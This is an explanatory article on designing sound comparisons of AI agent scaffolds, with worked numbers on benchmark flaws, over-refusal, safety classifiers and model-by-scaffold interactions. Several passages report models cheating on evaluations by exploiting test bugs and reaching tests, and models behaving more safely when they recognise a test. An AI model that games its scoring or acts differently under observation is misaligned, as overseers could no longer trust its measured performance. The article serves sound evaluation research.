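Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns empty answers sometimes scores well. In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests by looking things up in a database and changing it. In the airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The benchmark counts these tasks as successes if the database stays as it was, so an agent that returns empty answers scores 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. In WebArena, a test of using websites, the language-model judge accepted an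 empty reply as correct on tasks that had no answer.

An added mechanism can raise the score through this flaw without making the agent more useful. Suppose that out of 100 such tasks, an agent completes 25 of the 62 possible ones and leaves the database alone on 10 of the 38 impossible ones, for a score of 35%. The developer adds a step that tells the agent to check whether an action is allowed. The agent then acts less often, completing only 20 of the possible tasks and leaving the database alone on 25 of the impossible ones. Its score rises to 45%, although it helps fewer customers. Recognising an impossible request is a useful skill, but this scoring gives the same credit for giving up. The developer should report results for the two kinds of task separately, alongside the do-nothing score.

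The do-nothing agent gets a perfect result on the 20 harmful requests because an empty answer is never harmful. A low harm rate is therefore not enough by itself to measure quality.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in how they scored outcomes, and nine reported no result for a trivial agent. Scoring errors can also lower results. In the browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. The broken tasks would affect both arms equally if they ran at the same time. If the developer compared a new scaffold with a baseline score published a year earlier, the website changes could hide a gain or create an apparent loss.

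### Scores earned without doing the task

A capable agent may find a flaw in the scoring by itself. It might locate the expected answer, influence the program that scores its work, or write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, without completing any of them, because the benchmark didn't keep the agent away from the tests.

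Testers then have to decide how to count such runs, and that decision can matter more than anything else in the study. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June. METR usually measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

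| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (those runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs of the same model, yet the last is more than 20 times the first. Doubling a model's time horizon with a scaffold would be a remarkable success, but the choice of scoring rule had a much larger effect here. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. The middle estimate has such a wide interval because discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

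The problem would be smaller if cheating were equally common in both arms. But METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so an added mechanism may change the rate. A planner that repeatedly reminds the agent to pass all the tests could plausibly do so. Suppose that of 100 tasks, the base model solves 50 honestly and cheats on 10, while the wrapped system solves 48 honestly and cheats on 25.

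| Cheating counts as | Base model | Wrapped system | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% | 48% | −2 points |
| Discarded run | 56% | 64% | +8 points |
| Success | 60% | 73% | +13 points |

The middle rule favours the system that cheats more if agents mostly cheat on tasks they would otherwise fail, even though the rule looks neutral. Counting cheating as failure is the safest rule for a claim that the scaffold makes the model better at the work, because the agent gets no credit for work it did not do. This rule can be too harsh, since an agent that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. The developer should choose the rule before the test, report the number of cheating attempts in each arm, and show whether the gain remains under the other rules.

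### What the transcripts add

These rules can be applied only if someone notices the cheating. That usually requires reading the *transcript*, the full record of a run, which includes the prompts, the model's text, its commands and their results. NIST reports that its staff found and fixed cases of cheating in their evaluations with the help of AI tools that search transcripts.

Transcripts can also show that a model failed for some reason other than a lack of ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were variants of a refusal, which it typically entered with the tool meant for submitting answers. The institute concluded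 that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had not attempted. A scaffold that only stopped the refusals would have raised the model's score, and a developer could easily have mistaken the gain for better problem-solving.

A setting may also not do what its name suggests. The institute set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but two of them hardly used it. A developer should check whether the self-review step ran, how many drafts it flagged, and what the scaffold did with them.

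For self-review, the drafts kept in the transcripts are even more useful. If the scaffold adds nothing else before the draft, each draft is what the base model would have answered in that run. Suppose people read the 20 drafts and find 8 harmful ones, 6 of which the review flagged and replaced. Then the review clearly removed those 6. If they find only 3 harmful drafts, the review can have removed at most 3 or so, and most of the drop from 8 to 2 came from variation between runs or from the judge. This comparison needs no further calls to the model.

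Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so the choice of which to read matters. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend sampling both successes and failures, and looking especially at successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a limit, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. When they searched their own transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they missed clear refusals that were worded differently, so they had a language model classify each transcript instead.

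Such a classifier is another judge, with its own sensitivity and specificity. Dubois and colleagues advise checking it against human labels, including on transcripts where it found no cheating, and repeating the check whenever its underlying model changes. A developer comparing two arms should check the classifier in each, because one that is less likely to detect cheating in the wrapped system's longer transcripts would again create a gain.

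## Do fewer harmful answers mean a safer system?

Suppose people have read all 40 answers and confirmed the judge's counts, so self-review did reduce the harmful answers from 8 to 2. A scaffold that refused three quarters of all requests at random would also leave 8 × 0.25 = 2 harmful answers on average, but it would refuse three quarters of the harmless requests too, such as those for help with a recipe or a tax form.

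The developer's test can't detect blanket refusal, because all 20 requests are harmful. The developer also has to test harmless requests and report two rates together:

- *harmful compliance*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer
- *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses

Some of the harmless requests should look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because even a crude filter will usually allow a request for a recipe.

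Random refusal provides a yardstick for the two rates. If the base model refuses 2% of harmless requests and the scaffold then refuses a share q of everything at random,

harmful compliance = 0.4 × (1 − q)

over-refusal = 0.02 + 0.98 × q

Reducing harmful compliance to 10% requires a q of 0.75, which raises over-refusal to 75.5%. If self-review reaches the same 10% with an over-refusal rate of 6%, it must be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well.

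Two models can refuse similar shares of harmful inputs but very different shares of harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models had to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 82.8% of the toxins and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sonnet also refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, compared with 6.6% for Opus. The models were refusing to do a screening job rather than to help a user, and a refusal doesn't establish that the model had identified the sequence as dangerous.

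Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so a small rise in over-refusal affects many people. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and self-review prevents 30 harmful answers a day. If self-review also raises over-refusal from 2% to 6%, the service refuses about 4,000 more harmless requests a day, or 133 for every harmful answer prevented. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon, but not if they only contain insults. Because the choice depends on values, developers should publish both rates instead of combining them into one score.

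### A baseline that refuses as many harmless requests

A low over-refusal rate still doesn't show that self-review was needed. One extra sentence in the standing instructions, telling the model to refuse anything that could help someone cause harm, might work as well. So might a cheap filter that gives each request a risk score and refuses those above a threshold. The fair comparison is with a simple baseline set to the same over-refusal rate:

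1. Measure the over-refusal rate of the wrapped system, say 6%.
2. Run the filter on a separate set of harmless requests and move the threshold until it also refuses 6% of them.
3. Give both systems new requests of both kinds, check that their over-refusal rates still roughly agree, and compare harmful compliance.

In this invented example, the choice of threshold determines how good self-review looks.

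| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, lenient threshold | 2% | 7 |
| Filter, middle threshold | 6% | 4 |
| Filter, strict threshold | 12% | 2 |
| Self-review | 6% | 2 |

Self-review appears to prevent 5 more harmful answers than the lenient filter, but part of that difference comes from refusing more requests of every kind. When the two refuse harmless requests at the same rate, the difference is 2, which could easily be chance in a test this small.

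An instruction has no threshold to adjust, but the developer can write several versions, from mild to strict, and choose among them at random for each request. If the model refuses 4% of harmless requests under one version and 8% under another, using each for half of the requests gives a rate of 6%. If the rates can't be matched, the directional rule for budgets also applies, so fewer harmful answers count as a gain only if the baseline refuses at least as many harmless requests as the system being tested.

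Matching also takes far more harmless requests than most small tests include. A system with a 6% over-refusal rate has a 29% chance of refusing none of 20 harmless requests. To distinguish a rate of 6% from one of 3% with the usual 80% power, the developer needs about 750 harmless requests per arm.

### Anthropic's figures for its classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both rates for a commercial safeguard, a set of filters that check what goes into and comes out of a Claude model and block material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested the filters with 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get round the model's safety training.

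| Measure | Effect of the 2025 classifiers |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | Fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals in ordinary use | Rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Computing cost | Rose by 23.7% |

Blanket refusal can't explain these results. A filter that refused at random would have to reject about 95% of all traffic to produce the same fall in successful attempts.

The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but that doesn't rule out a real rise, just as "no significant loss of ability" doesn't rule out a real loss. If the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations, and Anthropic had compared two separate samples of 5,000, the 95% interval for the increase would be from just below zero to about 0.8 points. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a rise of 0.38 points would mean 3,800 extra refusals a day.

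Readers also have to check that both rates belong to the same version of a system. Anthropic's best-known result from 2025 is that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers, and none found one method that worked on all ten test questions. They were attacking a prototype that refused too many harmless queries to be practical. The low over-refusal figure belongs to a later version, which Anthropic had at that point tested on the machine-written prompts. Results on a fixed set of prompts also don't show the most that a person who adapts to the safeguard can obtain. In a public trial that February, one of 339 participants found a method that worked on all eight questions.

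An average rate of wrongful refusals over ordinary traffic can hide much higher rates for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A chemist would probably have been refused much more often than the average user. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection.

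Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports that a new version refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the original system, for about 1% more computation. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. In the technical report, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the team's reconstruction of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and compared with that rate the reduction is about a third. The 0.05% is also a share of all queries, and some of the refused ones may have been harmful, so mistaken refusals may be even rarer.

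Cunningham and colleagues made one comparison at matched refusal rates. They set the older design and an improved classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and paid people to attack both. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in about 695,000 attempts and 2 in the improved one in about 226,000, so the improved one's rate per attempt was about half as high. But if both designs were equally strong, there would still be a 25% chance of finding 2 or fewer of the 15 weaknesses in the improved one. The two classifiers also guarded different Claude models, although the team doesn't think this mattered much.

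Equal refusal rates on one kind of traffic don't guarantee equal rates on another. The team also built a detector that reads the model's internal activity and uses very little compute. When its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the same rate as the other classifiers, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than they did. A developer who expects scientists to use a system should match refusal rates on scientific requests.

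### Safety scores inside three scaffolds

Developers add classifiers to make a model safer, but they add most scaffolds for other reasons, and these can change a safety score by accident. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much. He *pre-registered* the study, which means that he filed his hypotheses and analysis plan publicly before collecting data. He tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, first directly and then in three scaffolds:

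- ReAct, here with only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's own text as tools.
- Multi-agent, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content, and the first copy may revise it once. This is the closest of the three to self-review.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits a task into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a last call combines the results.

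The tests were BBQ (800 questions about social bias), TruthfulQA (817 questions about common misconceptions), 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench that check whether a model refuses the right requests, and 500 questions on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. After exclusions, 60,112 scored evaluations remained.

| Version | Average safety score | Change from direct use | 95% interval |
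|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Gringras had set the equivalence margin at 2 points. ReAct and multi-agent stayed within it, although their small losses were statistically significant. Map-reduce produced one more unsafe answer for every 14 prompts.

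The averages hide larger changes that partly cancel out. When he compared each scaffold with direct use on each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the 2-point margin. The multi-agent critic raised scores by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy, but it lowered accuracy on some BBQ questions. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough information, and the other half can be answered from the passage. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the ambiguous questions and fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the clear ones. This resembles over-refusal, because the system avoided biased answers partly by declining to give correct ones. On a bias test with only ambiguous questions, the critic would have looked like an improvement.

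A follow-up experiment on 300 BBQ questions works like a placebo control. Three versions of a scaffold made the same four calls to the model, but with review instructions of different strength. The mildest version changed each model's accuracy by less than 4 points. An aggressive instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral). On the clear questions, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Most of the damage seems to have come from the wording of the review rather than from the extra calls.

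An aggressive check for misconceptions raised all six models' scores on TruthfulQA. Llama 4 gained the most, 18.7 points, but it gained 10.3 points with even the mildest version of the check. Gringras presents these follow-up results as descriptive because he didn't run the statistical tests he had registered for them.

The refusal benchmark combines harmless and unsafe prompts in a single score, which can rise simply because a system refuses less. It contains 375 harmless prompts and 125 unsafe ones, so a system that never refused anything would score 75%, slightly more than the 74.5% the models averaged in direct use. Map-reduce raised the score by 8.4 points. Part of this change was an improvement, as GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4's refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

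### The missing answer options

Much of map-reduce's loss came from the way the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions. When the model split a question into sub-questions, it usually left out the answer options. In the 150 splits that Gringras logged, option markers appeared in 75 of the original inputs but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the separate calls. The last call received the options again, along with partial answers written without them.

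To test this explanation, he put the options back into every sub-question and ran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions again on five models.

| Model | Safe answers, direct use | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
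| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Restoring the options recovered 29 of the 32 lost answers for Opus and 103 of 173, or about 60%, across the five models. The restored version also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery. Longer reasoning probably didn't cause the original loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered their scores by between 5.5 and 30 points.

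The drop in scores affects anyone who runs multiple-choice questions through this scaffold. But it is weak evidence that map-reduce makes a model more willing to do harm, because a scaffold that omits part of the question will lower scores on many kinds of test.

### The same question with and without options

Gringras then compared the two formats directly, using 220 questions that he gave to five models both with answer options and as open questions.

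| Test | With options | Open question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Except on the small set of facts about AI, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than ReAct or multi-agent did on average. It also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus with answer options (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus led without them (75.0% to 60.0%). Code scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge scored the open-ended ones, so the differences reflect both the format and the scoring. A developer whose scaffold turns a one-letter answer into a paragraph could see a change of this size even if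 the model's behaviour stayed the same.

The choice of scorer alone had large effects on the results. An earlier version of the study used keywords to identify refusals among answers to the refusal prompts. Gringras later replaced the keywords with a judge, as he had originally registered. The two methods agreed only modestly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. It put the rate at which intermediate calls leaked information at 39.3%, compared with 4.4% under the judge. For DeepSeek, it showed a 14.2-point weakening on borderline prompts, where the judge showed a 3.6-point change in the other direction. Agents write a lot of text around their decisions, and a keyword search can easily mistake that text for partial compliance.

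### Opposite effects on two models

Map-reduce barely changed sycophancy on average. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion was 33.8% in direct use and 34.2% with the scaffold. But the share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. A developer who tested the scaffold only on Llama 4 could have promised an 18.8-point safety gain to a customer who used Opus, which the scaffold made more sycophantic.

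One possible cause is that some sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or stated opinion. The final answers resisted the user's opinion 25.4% of the time when the sub-questions included these details, and 39.7% when they left them out. Opus repeated such details about twice as often as Llama 4. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and notes that it doesn't establish a cause.

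He also found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. These figures don't show that scaffolds are harmless, because large differences in difficulty between the benchmarks inflate the first figure and opposite movements like these shrink the second. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points between the best and worst versions.

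Gringras lists several limits to these results. Bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal are stand-ins for safety, and he didn't test whether the models help with weapons or cyberattacks, or whether they deceive. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. The scaffolds are plain versions without web search or document retrieval, and each measured effect includes the effect of the scaffold's particular prompts. The six models are all large chat models from February 2026. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, and Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing. When Opus is excluded, map-reduce's loss shrinks to 5.6 points and the small losses from the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. He also estimates that the average of the four benchmarks is too unreliable to use in deciding whether to release a model.

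Only 125 of the 2,617 test prompts contain a request that a model should refuse, so the 7.3-point loss is not comparable with the developer's drop from 8 harmful answers to 2.

### Safer or just more capable?

A mechanism may raise a safety score by improving the system's general capability. TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids repeating misconceptions, and a model with more factual knowledge will repeat fewer. A majority vote, which added 17 points on the MMLU-Pro exam questions, might well raise a truthfulness score too, although voting is not specific to safety.

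*Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on ability benchmarks into one capabilities score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Results on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability and the computing power used in training. These included tests of truthfulness and of resistance to a fixed set of attacks. Results on tests of bias, and of resistance to attacks that change in response to the model, tracked ability much less. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy and weapons-related risk.

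These correlations come from models of 2024 or earlier and may have changed. Gringras, writing two years later, still considers it an open question what safety benchmarks measure, so he included the questions about AI facts as a control with no safety content. No scaffold significantly lowered scores on the control, not even map-reduce, which lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points. So a general loss of ability doesn't obviously explain the TruthfulQA result. The control is imperfect, because nearly a third of its answers switched between right and wrong under map-reduce and the changes happened to cancel out.

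A developer can make the same check by running an ability test in both arms. Suppose that, across many models, each extra point on the ability test goes with an extra 0.8 points on the safety test. If the scaffold raises the ability score by 5 points, the developer should expect the safety score to rise by 5 × 0.8 = 4 points from that alone. A measured safety gain of 4 points would need no further explanation, and a gain of 10 would leave 6 points unexplained. This adjustment is rough because a relationship between different models may not hold when a scaffold changes one of them.

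Users benefit from more truthful answers whatever the cause, so the gain should count as an improvement in truthfulness. But it gives little reason to expect fewer harmful answers, since a more capable system may give more useful help when it complies with a dangerous request.

### Recognising the test

A model may also behave better because something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. Gringras cites research finding that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, though he didn't study this himself. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models not to misbehave covertly but could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

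If both arms recognise the same prompts as tests, both harm rates fall and the measured gain may be too small. A false gain arises when the added mechanism makes recognition more likely. Let a be the share of test prompts that the system recognises:

measured rate = a × rate when recognised + (1 − a) × rate when not recognised

Suppose the system gives harmful answers to 4% of the harmful requests it recognises as tests and 44% of the rest. The base model reads each request once and recognises 10% of the test requests, so its measured rate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 44% = 40%. With self-review, the model reads each request again, which raises recognition to 85% and lowers the measured rate to 0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 44% = 10%. These are the developer's two rates. In real use no request is a test, so both systems would give harmful answers to 44% of harmful requests.

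If the review question itself made the model treat every request as a test, the lower rate might well last instead, because the question would still be there in real use. To tell these cases apart, the developer can repeat the comparison with harmful requests taken from real conversations, which should contain fewer signs of a test. Transcripts in which the model mentions being tested are also useful evidence, but a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

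## Does the gain hold on other base models?

Every test of self-review so far has used the developer's own base model. Suppose the developer puts the same scaffold around a second model and gives it the same 20 requests.

| Harmful answers out of 20 | Without review | With review | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Second model | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The second model might refuse every request it recognises as dangerous. Its 4 harmful answers would then all come from requests whose danger it misses, and it would miss the danger again when the scaffold prompts it to review those drafts.

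An *interaction* is the case in which the effect of a scaffold depends on which base model is inside it. With two models, its size is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = effect on model A − effect on model B

In the table, the difference between the two models' drops is 30 − 0 = 30 percentage points. The average drop of 15 points matches neither model's result. Gringras found a more extreme case in his sycophancy tests, where the same scaffold raised one model's score and lowered another's.

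An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines the errors of two effects. In the invented pool used earlier, 20 shared requests gave a standard error of 11.3 points for one drop. If the second drop is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the difference between the drops has a standard error of √2 × 11.3, or 16 points. The 95% interval for the interaction runs from −1 to 61 points, so even a difference this large could be due to chance. The developer would need twice as many requests on each model to measure the difference as precisely as a single drop.

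### One model counts once

A study of one base model gives one observation of how a mechanism behaves across models, however many prompts it uses. If M models each get their own test, and the models are a fair sample of those the claim covers, then

variance of the average gain = (variance of the true gain between models + sampling variance of each measured gain) / M

Testing more prompts reduces only the sampling variance. A developer who tests one base model can't estimate the variance between models, because that requires results from at least two.

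Suppose a developer tests a mechanism on four models and measures gains of +20, +4, −2 and +6 points. The average is +7. The interval for the average over such models takes three steps:

1. The deviations from the average are 13, −3, −9 and −1. Their squares add up to 260, and √(260/3) gives a standard deviation of 9.3 points.
2. Dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 4.7 points.
3. With only four observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 7 ± 15, or about −8 to +22 points.

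The mechanism may therefore do nothing on average, even though the gain on one of the models was 20 points. The gain is even less certain for a customer who plans to use a fifth model. If gains follow a bell curve, the next measured gain should fall between about −26 and +40 points 95% of the time (7 ± 3.18 × 9.3 × √(1 + 1/4)). The developer would need about 16 models with the same spread to narrow the interval for the average to 5 points either way.

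The calculation also assumes that the four models are independent. Models from one company usually share training data, training methods and style, so a mechanism that helps one will often help the others. The design effect for prompts from one template applies here too. If two companies each supply two of the four models, and the correlation within a company is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.6 = 1.6, and the four models provide about as much information as 2.5 unrelated ones.

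### Three scaffolds on five models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a pre-registered study, tested directly for an interaction between model and scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The study used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. It planned for each of five models to attempt every question three times in each of three scaffolds, a total of 6,255 attempts. Answers were scored by code rather than by a judge.

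The first scaffold is ReAct. In the second, a multi-agent scaffold, a planner breaks up the task, an actor carries out the steps, and a rater decides whether the answer is good enough. In the third, the model writes a full plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives accuracy at Level 2, and the figures in brackets exclude attempts cut short by a technical fault.

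| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Plan, then execute | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) | 20 points (26) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) | 10 points (22) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) | 14 points (28) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

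A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the scaffolds had the same effect on every model (p < 0.0001), whichever attempts Starace counted. For GPT-5.5, the 6-point gap between the best and worst of the three scores is weak evidence of any effect. Such a gap can't be negative, so chance alone produces one, and no two scaffolds differed significantly on that model.

The headline 28-point gap for Opus shrinks to 14 points if every attempt counts. During the study, Anthropic's interface began returning an error code that the test software couldn't read, which ended 314 attempts. All of them used Anthropic models in the two scaffolds with a planner, and none used ReAct. Counting these attempts as wrong penalises only those two scaffolds. Leaving them out may favour the same two, because the error occurred after the software had removed earlier material from a long conversation, and long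 conversations are probably more common on hard questions.

With Opus, the multi-agent scaffold made 258 attempts at Level 2, of which 180 were correct and 43 hit the fault. Without the fault, its accuracy would have been between 69.8% (if all 43 had failed anyway) and 86.4% (if all 43 had succeeded), which puts its lead over ReAct between 14 and 31 points. Starace also kept only the questions that every combination of model and scaffold had completed at least once, and found a gap of 13.7 points. This doesn't independently support the lower figure, because faulty attempts at those questions still counted as wrong.

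The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct measures the tools and the structure together. The study's cleanest evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the base model comes from comparing the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools. With every attempt counted, the multi-agent scaffold scored 20 points higher than plan-then-execute on Haiku (interval 12 to 29) and 11 points lower on Gemini (interval 4 to 19).

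Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At Level 1, with the faulty attempts excluded, they did, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the prediction failed on the harder questions. The data fit two explanations. One is that Opus already answered 83% of the Level 1 questions with ReAct, which left little room for improvement. The other is that stronger models have more ability that a poor scaffold can waste.

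He had also predicted that the multi-agent scaffold would beat ReAct at Level 2. It did so clearly only for Anthropic models, and he concludes that a model's family matters more than its strength. The lead was 11 points for Haiku, 10 for Sonnet, 14 for Opus, 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5. The average lead is 8 points, with an interval of about 2 to 14 if the five models are treated as independent. If the three Claude models are averaged first, so that each company counts once, the lead is 6 points and the interval is −6 to +19. This interval includes zero, so the apparent general benefit depends on counting Anthropic's three models separately.

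The pattern across model families may come from differences in search rather than in the models. The search tool used each company's own search service where one was available, so the Claude results may partly reflect how Anthropic's search compares with the browser. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and the scaffolds might have a smaller or different effect with it on.

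### Pairs on a public leaderboard

Few researchers had run several models in the same scaffolds before 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Earlier work had tested four or more of the team's nine models in the same scaffold on only two of those benchmarks. The team ran its models across all nine, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. Several benchmarks had two scaffolds, typically one built for that benchmark and one general-purpose agent. The team also found that raising a model's reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons.

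Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT used a later version of this data, with 18 models, in *Just a Wrapper?*. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, switching from the general agent to a scaffold that debugs its own code made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching from the same general agent to a research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Two models picked at random had only about a 58% chance of ranking in the same order on GAIA with both scaffolds, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

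Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliable such rankings are, on a scale where 1 means that a repeat would give the same order. For finished systems, each with a fixed model and scaffold, the values ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 across benchmarks. For the models themselves, judged across scaffolds, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. They also calculated how well two different scaffolds agree on the order of the same models, and found values from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. Buyers can therefore rely on the leaderboard to rank products, but developers often can't rely on it to predict which model will do best in a new scaffold.

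Small studies can make these interactions look larger than they are. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, one scaffold tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on customer-service tasks. But each combination of model and scaffold attempted only 15 tasks, once each, so the gap grew from one task to three.

### Comparing a new harness with a second run

Changing the harness changes some results, and so does rerunning the same system. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses that people use in practice (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many runs unchanged. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harness also changed 13%, and switching model changed 26%.

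No harness led consistently. Each had the highest score on two of the seven models, two of them tied on the other, and no pair of harnesses differed significantly on average. But averages near zero hid large effects in particular pairs:

- With Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two.
- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

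The loss with Qwen probably came from how OpenCode handles responses that are cut off. Model providers cap the length of a single response. When Qwen hit the cap, Claude Code asked it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and the run ended. This happened in 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. Raising the cap on the affected tasks increased the successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but is not significant (p = 0.076). The problem would not appear with a model that writes shorter responses.

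The 14-point lead is less certain because it is the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks, and the two harnesses were within 2 points of each other when the same model attempted the 445 other tasks. DeepSeek's results on those tasks show why reruns are useful. In the first run, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was significantly behind OpenCode, by 3.4 points. Over both runs, no difference was significant.

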